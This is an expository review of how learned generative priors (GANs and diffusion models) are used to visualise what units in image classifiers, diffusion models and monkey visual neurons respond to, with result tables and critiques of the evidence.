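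z ← z + ε₁(E(G(z)) − z) + ε₂∇log p(c|G(z)) + noise.

When z is a code that no photograph would produce, G still tends to output something that looks like a photograph, and E then encodes that picture. Moving z towards the new code brings it closer to the codes of realistic images. G can also tolerate errors in its input code. Adding noise equal to 20% of the average fc6 activation to a real image's code did little harm to the output.

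The noiseless version uses the same three training losses as DGN-AM's generator. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the learned prior is the only difference between the two methods. Their experiments with the "planetarium" class show its effect. With ε₁ at zero, the walk stayed on one image. At small values it moved from one planetarium to another, and at large values it drifted to generic images unrelated to planetariums.

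The noise contributes very little in the best version. Langevin sampling pairs a gradient step of size s²/2 with noise of standard deviation s, so a class step of size 1 would need noise of about 1.4. The best version uses noise of 10⁻¹⁷, which is lost to rounding when added to a code value of ordinary size. The walk is therefore almost deterministic and can't draw images in proportion to p(x|c). Its variety must come mostly from the prior step and the random starting codes. Nguyen and colleagues justify choosing the three ε values separately by the results this gave. They found that more noise often made the images worse without reliably speeding up the walk.

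The denoiser formula doesn't strictly apply to this version either, because G was never trained on noisy codes. The theory led to a better method, but the one that worked best departs from the theory in both respects.

### Quality and variety

Nguyen and colleagues compared PPGN's images with real ImageNet photographs and with images from AC-GAN, a GAN trained with class labels. They used Inception, a separate classifier from Google, to judge how recognisable the images were. To assess variety, they measured the similarity between pairs of images from the same class, then counted the classes that were more varied than the least varied class of real photographs.

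| Images | Width in pixels | Recognised as the intended class | Inception score | Similarity within a class | Classes passing the variety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | – | – | 847 of 1,000 |

PPGN's images were far more recognisable than AC-GAN's. Nguyen and colleagues call the two methods similar in variety, but they compare 829 classes at one image size with 847 at another. At the same size, AC-GAN passes in 77 more classes. They give no figures for DGN-AM, so their only evidence that PPGN is more varied than DGN-AM is a set of side-by-side pictures, though the difference in those is plain. PPGN's volcanoes are dormant or erupting, have one peak or two, and stand above forests or glaciers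 under skies that range from midday blue to black.

The Inception score is meant to combine recognisability and variety, with higher scores being better. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2017) argues that it mainly tracks variety, and reports no reliable evidence that it measures image quality. If this is right, PPGN's low score mostly reflects a lack of variety compared with real photographs. The similarity figures are consistent with this.

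Greater variety in the generated images is useful when a unit responds to several kinds of image. Earlier work had identified one unit in AlexNet's fifth layer as a face detector. The images PPGN generated for this unit included human faces, dog faces and masks, along with houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. A method that produced only one composition could have missed the houses.

PPGN worked less well when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with an image-captioning network. It could generate a red car or a blue car on request, but it did badly on "people" and "giraffe", which were not categories in the generator's training data. The generator could also still produce fooling images, which the captioning network wrongly scored highly for the requested caption. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the captioning network is easily fooled and that the gradients from a caption's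 10 to 15 words may conflict.

The fc6 code also limits local detail because it mostly records an image's overall structure, which is also why it helps produce whole objects. When PPGN filled a missing square in a photograph, it often drew the right kind of object but failed to match the pixels around the edge. An extra penalty on mismatched surroundings improved the fit.

### Using ready-made GANs

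Later researchers could take a strong generator that someone else had trained. Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, studied a network trained to recognise 40 attributes of faces. They searched the codes of StyleGAN2, a GAN whose outputs here were photorealistic faces. StyleGAN2 first converts a random vector into an intermediate code w, and the search changed w to maximise

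f(G(w)) − λ‖w − ŵ‖²,

where ŵ is the average intermediate code. The search began at ŵ, and f was the average activation of one channel, a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different places.

Most results could pass for photographs of people. With a smaller λ, which acts like a higher optimisation strength β, the faces became caricatures. Repeated runs gave similar faces, so this method also tends to settle on one composition.

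Szabó and colleagues compared these faces with images made by ascent on pixels, using a hand-designed image representation. The two sets of images often shared distinctive features. The comparison also showed that a detail such as a face's apparent gender could stay the same over many runs and still be an artefact of the optimisation. In another test, they damaged a channel by reversing the signs of its largest weights, up to 39 of them. Most of these changes barely affected the face, but after enough damage the search could no longer move away from the average face. An average-looking face can therefore mean that the search found no direction to follow, even though the face looks as realistic as any other result.

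Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, looked for a description of a whole class instead of a single picture. They used BigGAN, which takes a random vector z of 140 numbers and a class embedding c of 128 numbers. The embedding determines the class, and z determines details such as pose. With the generator and classifier frozen, they changed only c to maximise

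E_z[log P(class | G(c, z))],

the average log-probability of the class over many random values of z. One embedding has to work for all of them, so the search can't succeed by finding a single good picture. Each trial took 200 steps and used 20 random vectors at a time, with a new set every 20 steps.

The original BigGAN produced unrecognisable patterns for "window screen". With a new embedding, it produced varied, recognisable screens, and classification accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The generator could already generate window screens, and only its embedding for them was poor. The method also found embeddings for scenes that were not among BigGAN's training classes. For 50 such scenes, accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.17 using the nearest ImageNet classes and 0.57 for real photographs.

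The results were more mixed on 50 ImageNet classes where BigGAN's images lacked variety. Li and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and is lower when the two sets match more closely.

| Images | FID | Classification accuracy | Average difference between two images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 0.90 | 0.70 |
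| Original BigGAN | 24.34 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| New embeddings, small search region | 38.39 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| New embeddings, large search region | 46.86 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Original embeddings plus large random noise | 84.61 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

By these measures, the new embeddings produced slightly more varied but considerably less realistic images. But in a survey, 52 participants, most of them university students, rated the new images on average as more varied than BigGAN's and about as realistic. Li and colleagues had picked the embedding for each class by hand from 20 candidates, however, so the survey doesn't measure how realistic an unselected result would look.

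The last row shows that an image can lie in a generator's range and still be implausible. Every image in the row came from BigGAN, but random changes to the embedding gradually turned daisies into unrecognisable patterns.

FID also needs careful interpretation because it depends on the Inception network, so optimising images with Inception can improve the score without making them look better. In a preliminary test with 30 classes and the large search region, FID was 31.62 with Inception as the scoring classifier and 46.85 with AlexNet, but Li and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the images.

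### Recent uses

Learned generators have not replaced hand-made penalties. *SALVE* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as features, only a few of which are active at a time. To visualise a feature, it starts from random noise and changes the pixels directly, with L2 and total-variation penalties. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) also avoids GANs and diffusion models when making images for regions of the human visual system, arguing that these models restrict the choice of architecture and training objective. DGN-AM's weaker results on GoogLeNet and ResNet give this concern some support, although code search can in principle use a score from any differentiable network.

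In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) build information about the score into the code space, so they don't need a separate search for each image. Their system, Vis-Lens, starts with a photograph's embedding from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. A variational autoencoder compresses the embedding into a code. During training, each photograph's code has its own normal prior, which depends on the target's measured response r. The prior has one centre for positive responses and another for negative ones, and its standard deviation is proportional to 1/|r|, so the codes for the strongest responses lie closest to the two centres.

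To raise a target's activity in a new image, Vis-Lens moves the image's code part of the way to the positive centre:

z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z,

where μ is the centre and α sets the size of the move. It decodes z′ into a new CLIP embedding, from which a frozen diffusion model draws the picture. The photographs that trained the code space have already shown where high responses lie, so no gradient from the target is needed at this stage.

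Zhao and Wang compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, which moves the CLIP embedding along a straight line, in one direction to increase activity and in the other to decrease it. Across seven brain regions, Vis-Lens gave the larger predicted increase in three, BrainACTIV did in another three, and they tied in one. Vis-Lens was better at lowering activity in all seven, and in four of them BrainACTIV raised activity when it was meant to lower it. The Vis-Lens images also had a lower FID for every region.

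A separate computer model predicted all the brain responses in these tests, and nobody has yet measured people's brain responses to the images. For artificial networks, Zhao and Wang show examples for one unit in each of two models. The Vis-Lens images activated both units more strongly than BrainACTIV's did, but it was harder to tell what the images for the second unit, in a vision transformer, had in common.

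## How do diffusion models serve as the prior?

A GAN turns a code into an image in one pass, so a search can influence the image only by changing the code. A diffusion model starts from noise and takes tens or hundreds of denoising steps, so the score can influence the image in two ways. Guidance adds the gradient of the score to every step. The other method leaves the steps unchanged and searches for starting noise that leads to a high-scoring image.

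### Adding the gradient to each step

Training mixes a clean image x₀ with normal noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

The time-step t sets the amount of noise. At t = 0, a_t is 1 and the image is clean. At the last time-step, T, a_t is close to 0 and the image is almost entirely noise. The network's estimate of ε is ε_θ(x_t, t). The sampler starts from pure noise x_T and works backwards, drawing each x_{t−1} from a normal distribution with a small variance Σ and a mean μ that it computes from ε_θ(x_t, t).

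Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer this process towards a chosen class y. By Bayes' rule, the sampler should now draw x_{t−1} with probability proportional to

p(x_{t−1}|x_t) · p(y|x_{t−1}).

The log of the first factor is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant. If the steps are small, the log of the second is nearly a straight line over the range that matters, with slope g = ∇log p(y|x) at μ. Adding (x − μ)ᵀg and completing the square gives another normal distribution, with the same variance and the mean moved to μ + Σg. Classifier guidance therefore works like this:

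1. Start from pure noise.
2. Compute μ and Σ as usual.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier to get g.
4. Draw the next image from a normal distribution with mean μ + sΣg and variance Σ.
5. Repeat until the image is clean.

The number s is the guidance scale, and the derivation gives s = 1.

Some samplers, the best known being DDIM, add no noise after the start, so they have no Σ to multiply the gradient by. For these, Dhariwal and Nichol use the gradient g to adjust the noise estimate. The denoiser formula from earlier gives ∇log p(x_t) = −ε_θ/√(1 − a_t), so adding g to ∇log p(x_t) means replacing ε_θ with ε_θ − √(1 − a_t) · g.

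### Why the guidance scale matters

In theory, the guidance scale s should be 1. When Dhariwal and Nichol used this setting with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. Raising s to 10 increased the probability to nearly 100% and made the samples for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" much more convincing. An exact sampler with an accurate classifier would have produced corgis at s = 1, so some part of the approximation was at fault. Dhariwal and Nichol did not trace which part.

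The measurements at 256 pixels show the drawback of the larger scale. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region real images occupy, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region generated images occupy.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | No guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
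| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | No guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The guidance scale s can behave quite differently from the optimisation strength β, even though s · log p(y|x) is the log of p(y|x)^s. Suppose every clean image either clearly belongs to the class or clearly doesn't, so that p(y|x₀) is always 1 or 0. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes nothing, so at every positive β, q* gives the images of the class in their natural proportions. But the class of a heavily noised image is uncertain, and there guidance at s = 10 pushes ten times as hard as at s = 1. Stronger guidance should therefore favour images whose class is recognisable even through noise, at the expense of the rest of the class, which is consistent with the fall in recall.

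A guided sampler can also exploit the classifier's errors. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that classifier guidance amounts to a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. It adds that guided models may do well on measures such as FID partly because those measures also depend on a classifier. Its method uses no classifier and instead combines the noise estimates of two diffusion models, only one of which receives the class label.

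Dhariwal and Nichol report raising the guidance scale s tenfold without producing adversarial examples. But *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) got better results by training the guiding classifier to resist adversarial changes. FID improved, and human raters clearly preferred the new images to those from ordinary guidance with the same label and random seed. This suggests that poor classifier gradients had been limiting image quality, even when the images were not obviously adversarial.

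### What should the score be computed on?

An ordinary classifier isn't trained on images that are mostly noise, so its gradient on such images may be meaningless. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained a classifier on noisy images. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) object that this is often infeasible because it takes a lot of computation and the training data may be unavailable, as with medical images.

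A cheaper answer is to score the clean image that the network predicts at each step. Rearranging the mixing formula gives the prediction

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √a_t.

The sampler computes f(x̂₀) and backpropagates to x_t through one application of the denoiser. In the earlier example, an ideal denoiser always predicts x₂ = 0, so the gradient of f(x̂₀) has no component along x₂, where f has a misleading slope of 10. One-step guidance therefore removes the same part of the gradient as code search does.

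But x̂₀ is an average over possible clean images. At high noise, these images differ so widely that their average is a blur that may resemble none of them. Wallace and colleagues show that, for the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", a single denoising step gives a poor idea of the image that 50 steps produce. The score is therefore least reliable in the early steps, which largely determine the picture's layout.

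Guidance works with any differentiable score. *Semantix* (2025), a method for transferring style from one image to another, describes the general form, in which the sampler adds the weighted gradient of a designed "energy function" at every step. In 2023, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used energy-guided diffusion to generate images that excite computer models of neurons in the visual cortex. *MindPilot* (2026), which cites that work, guides a diffusion model with EEG, the electrical activity recorded at a viewer's scalp.

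### Searching for the starting noise

With a sampler such as DDIM, the starting noise completely determines the finished image. Writing the whole sampler as a function S, the search becomes

maximise f(S(x_T)) over x_T.

One way to use a diffusion model as the prior is to optimise its starting noise, as code search optimises a generator's latent code. The classifier is given only finished images, so it doesn't need to be trained on noisy ones, and there is no need to predict the finished image from a noisy one in a single step.

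The obstacle is memory, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step, which for 50 steps of a large model comes to nearly a terabyte. Wallace and colleagues' method, DOODL, uses a sampler that can run exactly in reverse, so it can reconstruct the intermediate images during the backward pass instead of storing them. After each update, DOODL rescales the noise to its original length to keep it typical of the noise the model trained on.

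DOODL's developers compared it with their own runs of one-step guidance. One test used specialised classifiers to make Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, draw bird species, dog breeds and aircraft that were rare in its training data. The table gives the change in FID relative to unguided images; a decrease is an improvement.

| Images | DOODL | One-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −3.2% | +6.1% |
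| Dogs | −5.3% | +0.27% |
| Aircraft | −0.4% | +13.7% |

In another test, the score rewarded resemblance to a particular dog in a photograph. Most raters agreed that the image showed the same dog in the requested setting for 14% of DOODL's images, compared with 1% for one-step guidance and 2% for no guidance. When the score was a model's rating of visual appeal, the two guidance methods were nearly level. DOODL won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%, but it was more likely to warp the content of the picture. Exact gradients seem to help most when the score depends on fine detail.

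### What keeps noise search near the data?

A GAN's short code restricts which images it can produce, but a diffusion model's starting noise is longer and doesn't restrict them in the same way. Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024) note in *D-Flow* that an idealised sampler pairs every possible output with exactly one starting point. Such a sampler can therefore produce any image, including fooling images.

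The protection comes instead from the direction in which the search moves. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the finished image with respect to the starting noise. A small gradient step on the noise changes the image in proportion to

J Jᵀ ∇f.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues show that in a perfectly trained model, J results from repeated multiplication by covariance matrices. Each matrix describes the variation among the clean images that could have produced a given noisy image. Multiplying by it strengthens the directions in which those images vary a lot and weakens the others.

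This effect can be strong. Suppose the data in the worked example have a slight thickness, with the sampler S(z) = (z₁, 0.01·z₂), so that real points lie within about 0.01 of the axis. J is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, and J Jᵀ turns the gradient (1, 10) into (1, 0.001). For each unit it moves along the data, noise search therefore moves only 0.001 units off them, compared with 10 for plain ascent.

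The search can still go too far if it runs for long enough. The output (1, 10), for instance, comes from the noise (1, 1000), and no random draw would produce an entry of 1,000. Ben-Hamu and colleagues therefore offer an optional penalty on the length r of the noise. With d dimensions it is

r²/2 − (d − 1) · log r,

which is smallest at r = √(d − 1), close to the typical length. Like DOODL's rescaling, it checks only the length, so the atypical codes described earlier would pass. Ben-Hamu and colleagues also doubt that penalising improbable images would help, since their model rated an ImageNet test picture as more likely after they blacked out its middle.

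### Cost and closeness to the prior

Guidance produces an image in a single run of the sampler, whereas optimising the starting noise requires a full run for each update. With 25 denoising steps, one-step guidance needs 25 forward and 25 backward passes through the denoiser. Fifteen updates of the starting noise need 375 of each, and more if the method saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. Ben-Hamu and colleagues typically used only six network evaluations per sampling run, but reported that one 128-pixel image took 5 to 15 minutes. Large text-to-image models could take 30 to 40 minutes.

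The extra computation doesn't necessarily tighten the constraint. During guidance, more denoising follows every push except the last and can remove whatever the push made implausible. The pushes also shrink with Σ towards the end. But a large s can move the noisy image into regions where the denoiser wasn't trained, and its corrections there may be poor.

The departure from the prior is at least measurable. A guided step and an unguided step from the same point are two normal distributions with equal variance, and the KL divergence between them is

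½ s² gᵀΣg.

The sum of these terms, averaged over guided runs, is an upper limit on how far guidance moves the distribution of finished images from the model's own. If the gradients stayed the same, doubling s would quadruple this limit.

Noise search leaves the model's denoising steps unchanged. If the starting noise were drawn at random, the image would be as plausible as any ordinary sample. But the search chooses the noise for its score, so the image's plausibility depends on how far the noise has moved from typical draws. A simple way to limit this movement is to start from a random draw and take only a few small steps.

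### Neurons of image classifiers

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) used this kind of search to visualise neurons in a classifier's last layer before the class outputs. Its generator was Stable Diffusion, which runs the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and then decodes the result with a variational autoencoder. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a table of numbers that the model takes as input.

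For each neuron, the procedure was:

1. Take the five training images that activate the neuron most, and have a vision-language model list the objects in them.
2. Generate eight images of each object, and keep the prompt whose images give the highest average activation.
3. Starting from that prompt, adjust the noise and the prompt embedding to maximise the neuron's activation in the finished image.

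The search can give every denoising step its own prompt embedding, and it also adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt that Stable Diffusion uses for classifier-free guidance. This makes the prior looser than in DOODL or D-Flow, because the search can reach embeddings that no sentence would produce. In a related experiment with two classifiers, the step size was 0.025 for the embeddings and 0.00025 for the noise, over 15 updates. The optimiser, Adam, usually moves each number by about the step size or less per update. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 and would have shifted by only about 0.004, so most of the change probably came through the embeddings.

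The images distinguished neurons that would otherwise have looked alike. Four neurons in a 152-layer network responded to water, but each responded strongly only to the type of water in its own image. The prompt "water" had activated such specialised neurons only weakly, while the optimised images activated them more than any training image did. Two other neurons seemed to respond to red sand, one to piles of it and the other to larger chunks.

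Augustin and colleagues also changed real photographs to raise or lower the activation of one neuron while keeping the main object fixed. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed the sand. An earlier method without a generative prior reached higher activations, but its images were mostly artificial patterns. Using the prior therefore led to somewhat lower activations but produced images that people could interpret.

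To measure whether such neurons respond to the background, they calculated the share of each neuron's activation that came from outside the main object. It was 77–86% for four neurons that earlier work had labelled as background features and 31–50% for four labelled as object features. They note that the penalty that protects the object pushes the search towards changing the background, which raises the share for both groups.

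In a separate experiment, Augustin and colleagues searched for images that CLIP, used as a classifier, confidently assigned to a class but a standard ImageNet classifier did not. They generated images of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron" and of spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". They then found real photographs of the same kinds that CLIP mislabelled in the same way, so these errors can't be artefacts of the generator, though the check covers only a few classes.

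Besides using a diffusion model, Augustin and colleagues kept these images realistic by averaging the score over 16 random crops with added noise, which they found helped prevent adversarial changes. DOODL also uses 16 crops. Stable Diffusion's weaknesses carry over to the images. One neuron's images had badly drawn hands and feet, and a concept that the generator can't draw will never appear in a visualisation.

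### When the diffusion model is the network under study

The internal units of a diffusion model can also be visualised. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) do this with a method called latent visualization by optimization (LVO). They studied one layer of a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, and visualised either the layer's raw channels or the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on it.

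At most time-steps, a diffusion model is never trained on clean images, which is the reverse of a classifier's difficulty with noise. A feature can also respond to different things at different time-steps, of which there are 1,000. LVO handles this in four stages.

To choose time-steps, LVO runs the model on its training set and records how often each feature is among the 20 most active at each time-step. It then selects up to three peaks in this frequency, at least 100 time-steps apart, and makes a separate visualisation for each.

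LVO makes a starting image by steering, which means amplifying the chosen feature during generation. At each time-step where the feature is normally active, LVO adds λd to the layer's activity, where d is the feature's direction and λ is a multiple of the feature's largest recorded activation. The best multiple was 50 for raw channels and 500 for autoencoder features.

**Optimising.** The search changes a clean latent z, starting from the steered image. Before each pass through the network, LVO adds the amount of noise that belongs to the chosen time-step:

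z_noisy = √a_t · z + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

with a new ε each time. It then takes a gradient step on z to raise the feature's activation, and repeats this 100 times, which takes about a minute per feature.

LVO regularises the optimisation with small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which make the result less dependent on exact positions. It also filters the gradient to weaken its high-frequency part and penalises latent values beyond ±3, which were rare in the decoder's training. For autoencoder features, it keeps the mean of the latent near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. Raw channels worked better with total variation and gradient smoothing instead.

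Each LVO update uses one pass at one time-step and never runs the denoising process, so no later denoising step can correct an implausible latent. The diffusion model acts as a prior only by supplying the starting image, and hand-made penalties provide the rest of the regularisation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski acknowledge that searching the codes of a generator gives stronger guarantees, but they found their softer method sufficient. Without the starting image, every feature they tested collapsed into high-frequency noise. The matched noise helped some features and harmed others, so they tried each feature with and without it and reported the better result.

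Raw channels gave confused pictures. One channel's picture mixed fur, eyes, noses and feathers, and the dataset images that activated the channel showed dogs, cats and bears. Pictures for the autoencoder features were often clearer. Feature 9984 produced strokes running from top left to bottom right, at every peak and with different random seeds. The dataset images that activated it shared this diagonal layout but no object or texture, and the layout would have been hard to notice from those images alone.

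Szokalski and Modrzejewski interpret the high activations of raw channels as a sign of adversarial solutions. The channel with the animal parts reached 14.3, compared with 3–5 in normal use. But feature 9984 reached 10.6, compared with a usual maximum of 3–4, which is a similar ratio. Activation therefore doesn't distinguish the meaningful images from the adversarial ones, and the judgement depends on how the images look.

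Szokalski and Modrzejewski evaluated the images only by eye, comparing them with dataset examples and steered pictures, on the grounds that no accepted measure of interpretability exists. They also chose the settings by eye, using features from the first 30 of each kind, whereas most of the features they present as successes are numbered close to or above 10,000. They describe many autoencoder features as clear but don't say what proportion were. One feature's image changed from a muddy texture to a cable-like structure under stronger regularisation. The feature's dataset examples also contained cables, which supports the second image, but someone who knows those examples may prefer settings that match them.

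The model under study also draws the starting image, so a visualisation might just repeat what steering put there. Feature 9984 is good evidence against this, since its steered images had no consistent diagonal structure. Feature 10331 is less clear. Its visualisations showed a human figure at two of its three peaks, but the third was a plain picture much like the starting image, with an activation of 1.8 compared with 6.7 at the strongest peak. The feature may respond to something else at that time-step, or the search may have failed to move away from the starting image.

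## Do realistic prototypes show the network or the generator?

DGN-AM searches a generator's codes for an image that activates a chosen unit in the network under study, so the resulting prototype depends on both networks. Nguyen and colleagues obtained a prototype for "lawn mower" that included grass, and took this as a sign that the unit had learned to respond to grass. But the generator also learned from photographs, where lawn mowers often stand on grass, so it might produce grass even if the classifier doesn't respond to it.

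In a variant of the earlier two-dimensional example, let x₁ measure how much an image looks like a lawn mower and x₂ how much grass it contains, and suppose the two are equal in every photograph. An accurate generator then has the form G(z) = (z, z). Consider two classifiers, one with the score f = x₁, which uses only the mower, and one with the score f = x₂, which uses only the grass. Since f(G(z)) = z for both, code search takes the same path and returns the same picture, so we can't tell from the picture which classifier produced it.

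A generator can also hide a feature that the network does use. In the original example, where G(z) = (z, 0), classifiers with slopes of 10, 0 and −3 along x₂ all yield the same prototype. They agree on all real data and differ only on other inputs. Missing this difference hardly matters when studying how a network handles ordinary photographs, but it does matter when looking for strange inputs that make the network fail.

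### The case for weak priors

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) places methods on a spectrum by how strongly they restrict the image. The spectrum runs from unrestricted search, which produces adversarial patterns, to searching a dataset for real images that activate the unit. Learned priors lie close to the dataset end.

Olah and colleagues favour weaker priors because they help separate cause from correlation. A photograph that activates a unit also contains many things that merely accompany the cause. If a search starts from noise with a weak prior, a feature appears mainly because it raised f. A learned prior reintroduces the accompanying features. Olah and colleagues grant that learned priors give the most photorealistic images, but warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior.

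They made their own images with simple restrictions. The optimiser adjusted the strengths of wave patterns instead of individual pixels, with a correction for the usual correlations between colours. At each step it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%. These restrictions favour patterns that survive small movements, but contain no information about lawns.

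Weak priors can still mislead. One unit's image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, penalising similarity between them. The new images shared a fur-like texture, but some had no eyes. The real photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, Olah and colleagues note that the penalty can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

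Human taste also affects the result. The *Feature Visualization* page of the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers adjust the objective and other settings after looking at the images, as Nguyen and colleagues did with DGN-AM.

### The case for learned priors

The main argument for a learned prior is that a weak prior can make a network look cruder than it is. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that the repeated fragments hand-designed penalties produce may come from the search, even though they suggest that the classifier learned only local details, such as the shiny green skin of a bell pepper.

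DGN-AM produced whole objects from the same classifier, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even the classifier's last layer captures a good deal of global structure. That conclusion depends on the generator not having supplied the structure by itself, so they tested this with two controls, both using the same fixed generator.

### Networks trained on altered images

For the first control, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture. Each learned the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each class, for 2,000 in total. For one network, the altered images were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. For another, their colour channels were reordered from red-green-blue to blue-red-green. For the third, they were blurred.

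The prototypes for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp detail. Those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* concludes in its supplementary captions that the prior is "not so strong that it always generates beautiful images".

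This is good evidence that the score can override the generator's biases. But each network had to distinguish an ordinary brambling (a kind of finch) from an altered one, so f presumably rose steeply in the direction of the alteration. The control doesn't show what the generator adds in features that don't affect f. For example, if a network turns every photograph grey before processing it, its scores can't depend on hue, yet a generator trained on colour photographs would presumably still draw the prototype in colour. Neither control includes a case like this.

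The cut-up images are also weaker evidence about an ordinary classifier than they seem. The control network had to learn how the parts of an object are arranged, because for many classes only the arrangement distinguished the ordinary copy from the altered one. A standard CaffeNet is not trained on that task and might classify well without learning the arrangement.

The result may also depend on the generator, since one that produces only convincing photographs might have failed the same test. DGN-AM's generator can produce images of things absent from its training data. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study of monkey neurons that used the same generator, describes it as more expressive than a conventional GAN because unfamiliar codes can produce patterns that resemble no particular object.

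Nguyen and colleagues also visualised one network every 10,000 training steps. Early prototypes for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and by about 300,000 steps they had gradually changed to show the clothing itself. The generator stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from the classifier. Features that appear in every prototype could still come from the generator.

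Image quality, however, is a poor guide to how accurately a network recognises a particular class. Prototypes for the classes that CaffeNet recognised least accurately looked as good as those for the classes it recognised best. Two networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet, with validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%, also gave recognisable prototypes, though worse ones than a network with 57.4% accuracy.

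### Whole buses and parts of buses

Many DGN-AM prototypes don't show a whole object. Prototypes for dog classes often showed patches of fur instead of a dog standing on four legs. The second control tested whether this was a failure of the method or a property of the units.

Nguyen and colleagues chose five classes whose prototypes lacked a canonical view (a standard picture of the whole object). They moved the canonical photographs from each class into a new class of their own, then added altered copies of existing photographs (data augmentation) to bring every class up to about 1,300 images. They then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes.

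The units for the new classes produced canonical prototypes, such as an entire school bus with wheels and windows and an Irish terrier on its feet. The units for the remaining photographs produced the same kinds of partial view as before. In the original training set, canonical photographs were rare in these five classes and more common in five others whose prototypes often did show the whole object:

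| Prototype usually not canonical | Canonical share of photographs | Prototype often canonical | Canonical share of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The two school-bus units did not both produce whole buses, so the generator probably doesn't impose whole objects on every prototype. This control is also closer to ordinary conditions than the altered images are. But the share of canonical photographs can't be the only influence, because cup and joystick differ by only one percentage point and gave opposite results. The new classes were also unusually narrow. The canonical school-bus class would have started with about 26 photographs (2% of about 1,300), and augmentation doesn't add new buses.

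A prototype with wheels also doesn't prove that the unit uses wheels. Every photograph in the new class showed a bus with wheels, so a generator that associates buses with wheels could add them to a picture that the classifier recognises by its yellow paint. To find out whether the unit uses wheels, someone would have to remove them from real photographs and see whether the activation fell.

Another check compares DGN-AM with an earlier method that slides a patch across real photographs and records where covering the image lowers a unit's activation. For a network trained on scenes, the two methods mostly led to the same descriptions of hidden units. DGN-AM's images also showed that a unit people had labelled as responding to television screens responded to people on television too.

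### Neurons in living monkeys

Researchers know roughly what a class unit's prototype should look like from the unit's label, so they may accept a picture because it matches that expectation. Neurons in an animal's brain have no labels, and nobody chose what they respond to. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues searched a generator's codes for images that made neurons fire strongly in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, which handles complex visual patterns.

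They used a genetic algorithm because nobody can backpropagate through a living brain. The algorithm shows the animal a set of generated images, records the neuron's firing rate for each, and builds the next set by combining and slightly changing the codes whose images produced the highest rates. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) later tested this gradient-free search more systematically on units of artificial networks.

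Ponce and colleagues report that the evolved images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. They also found that a new image's similarity to the evolved images predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to it. The second result is more informative, because high activation shows only that something in the image drives the neuron. If the evolved images had consisted mainly of features the generator tends to produce, similarity to them should have predicted little about the neuron's response.

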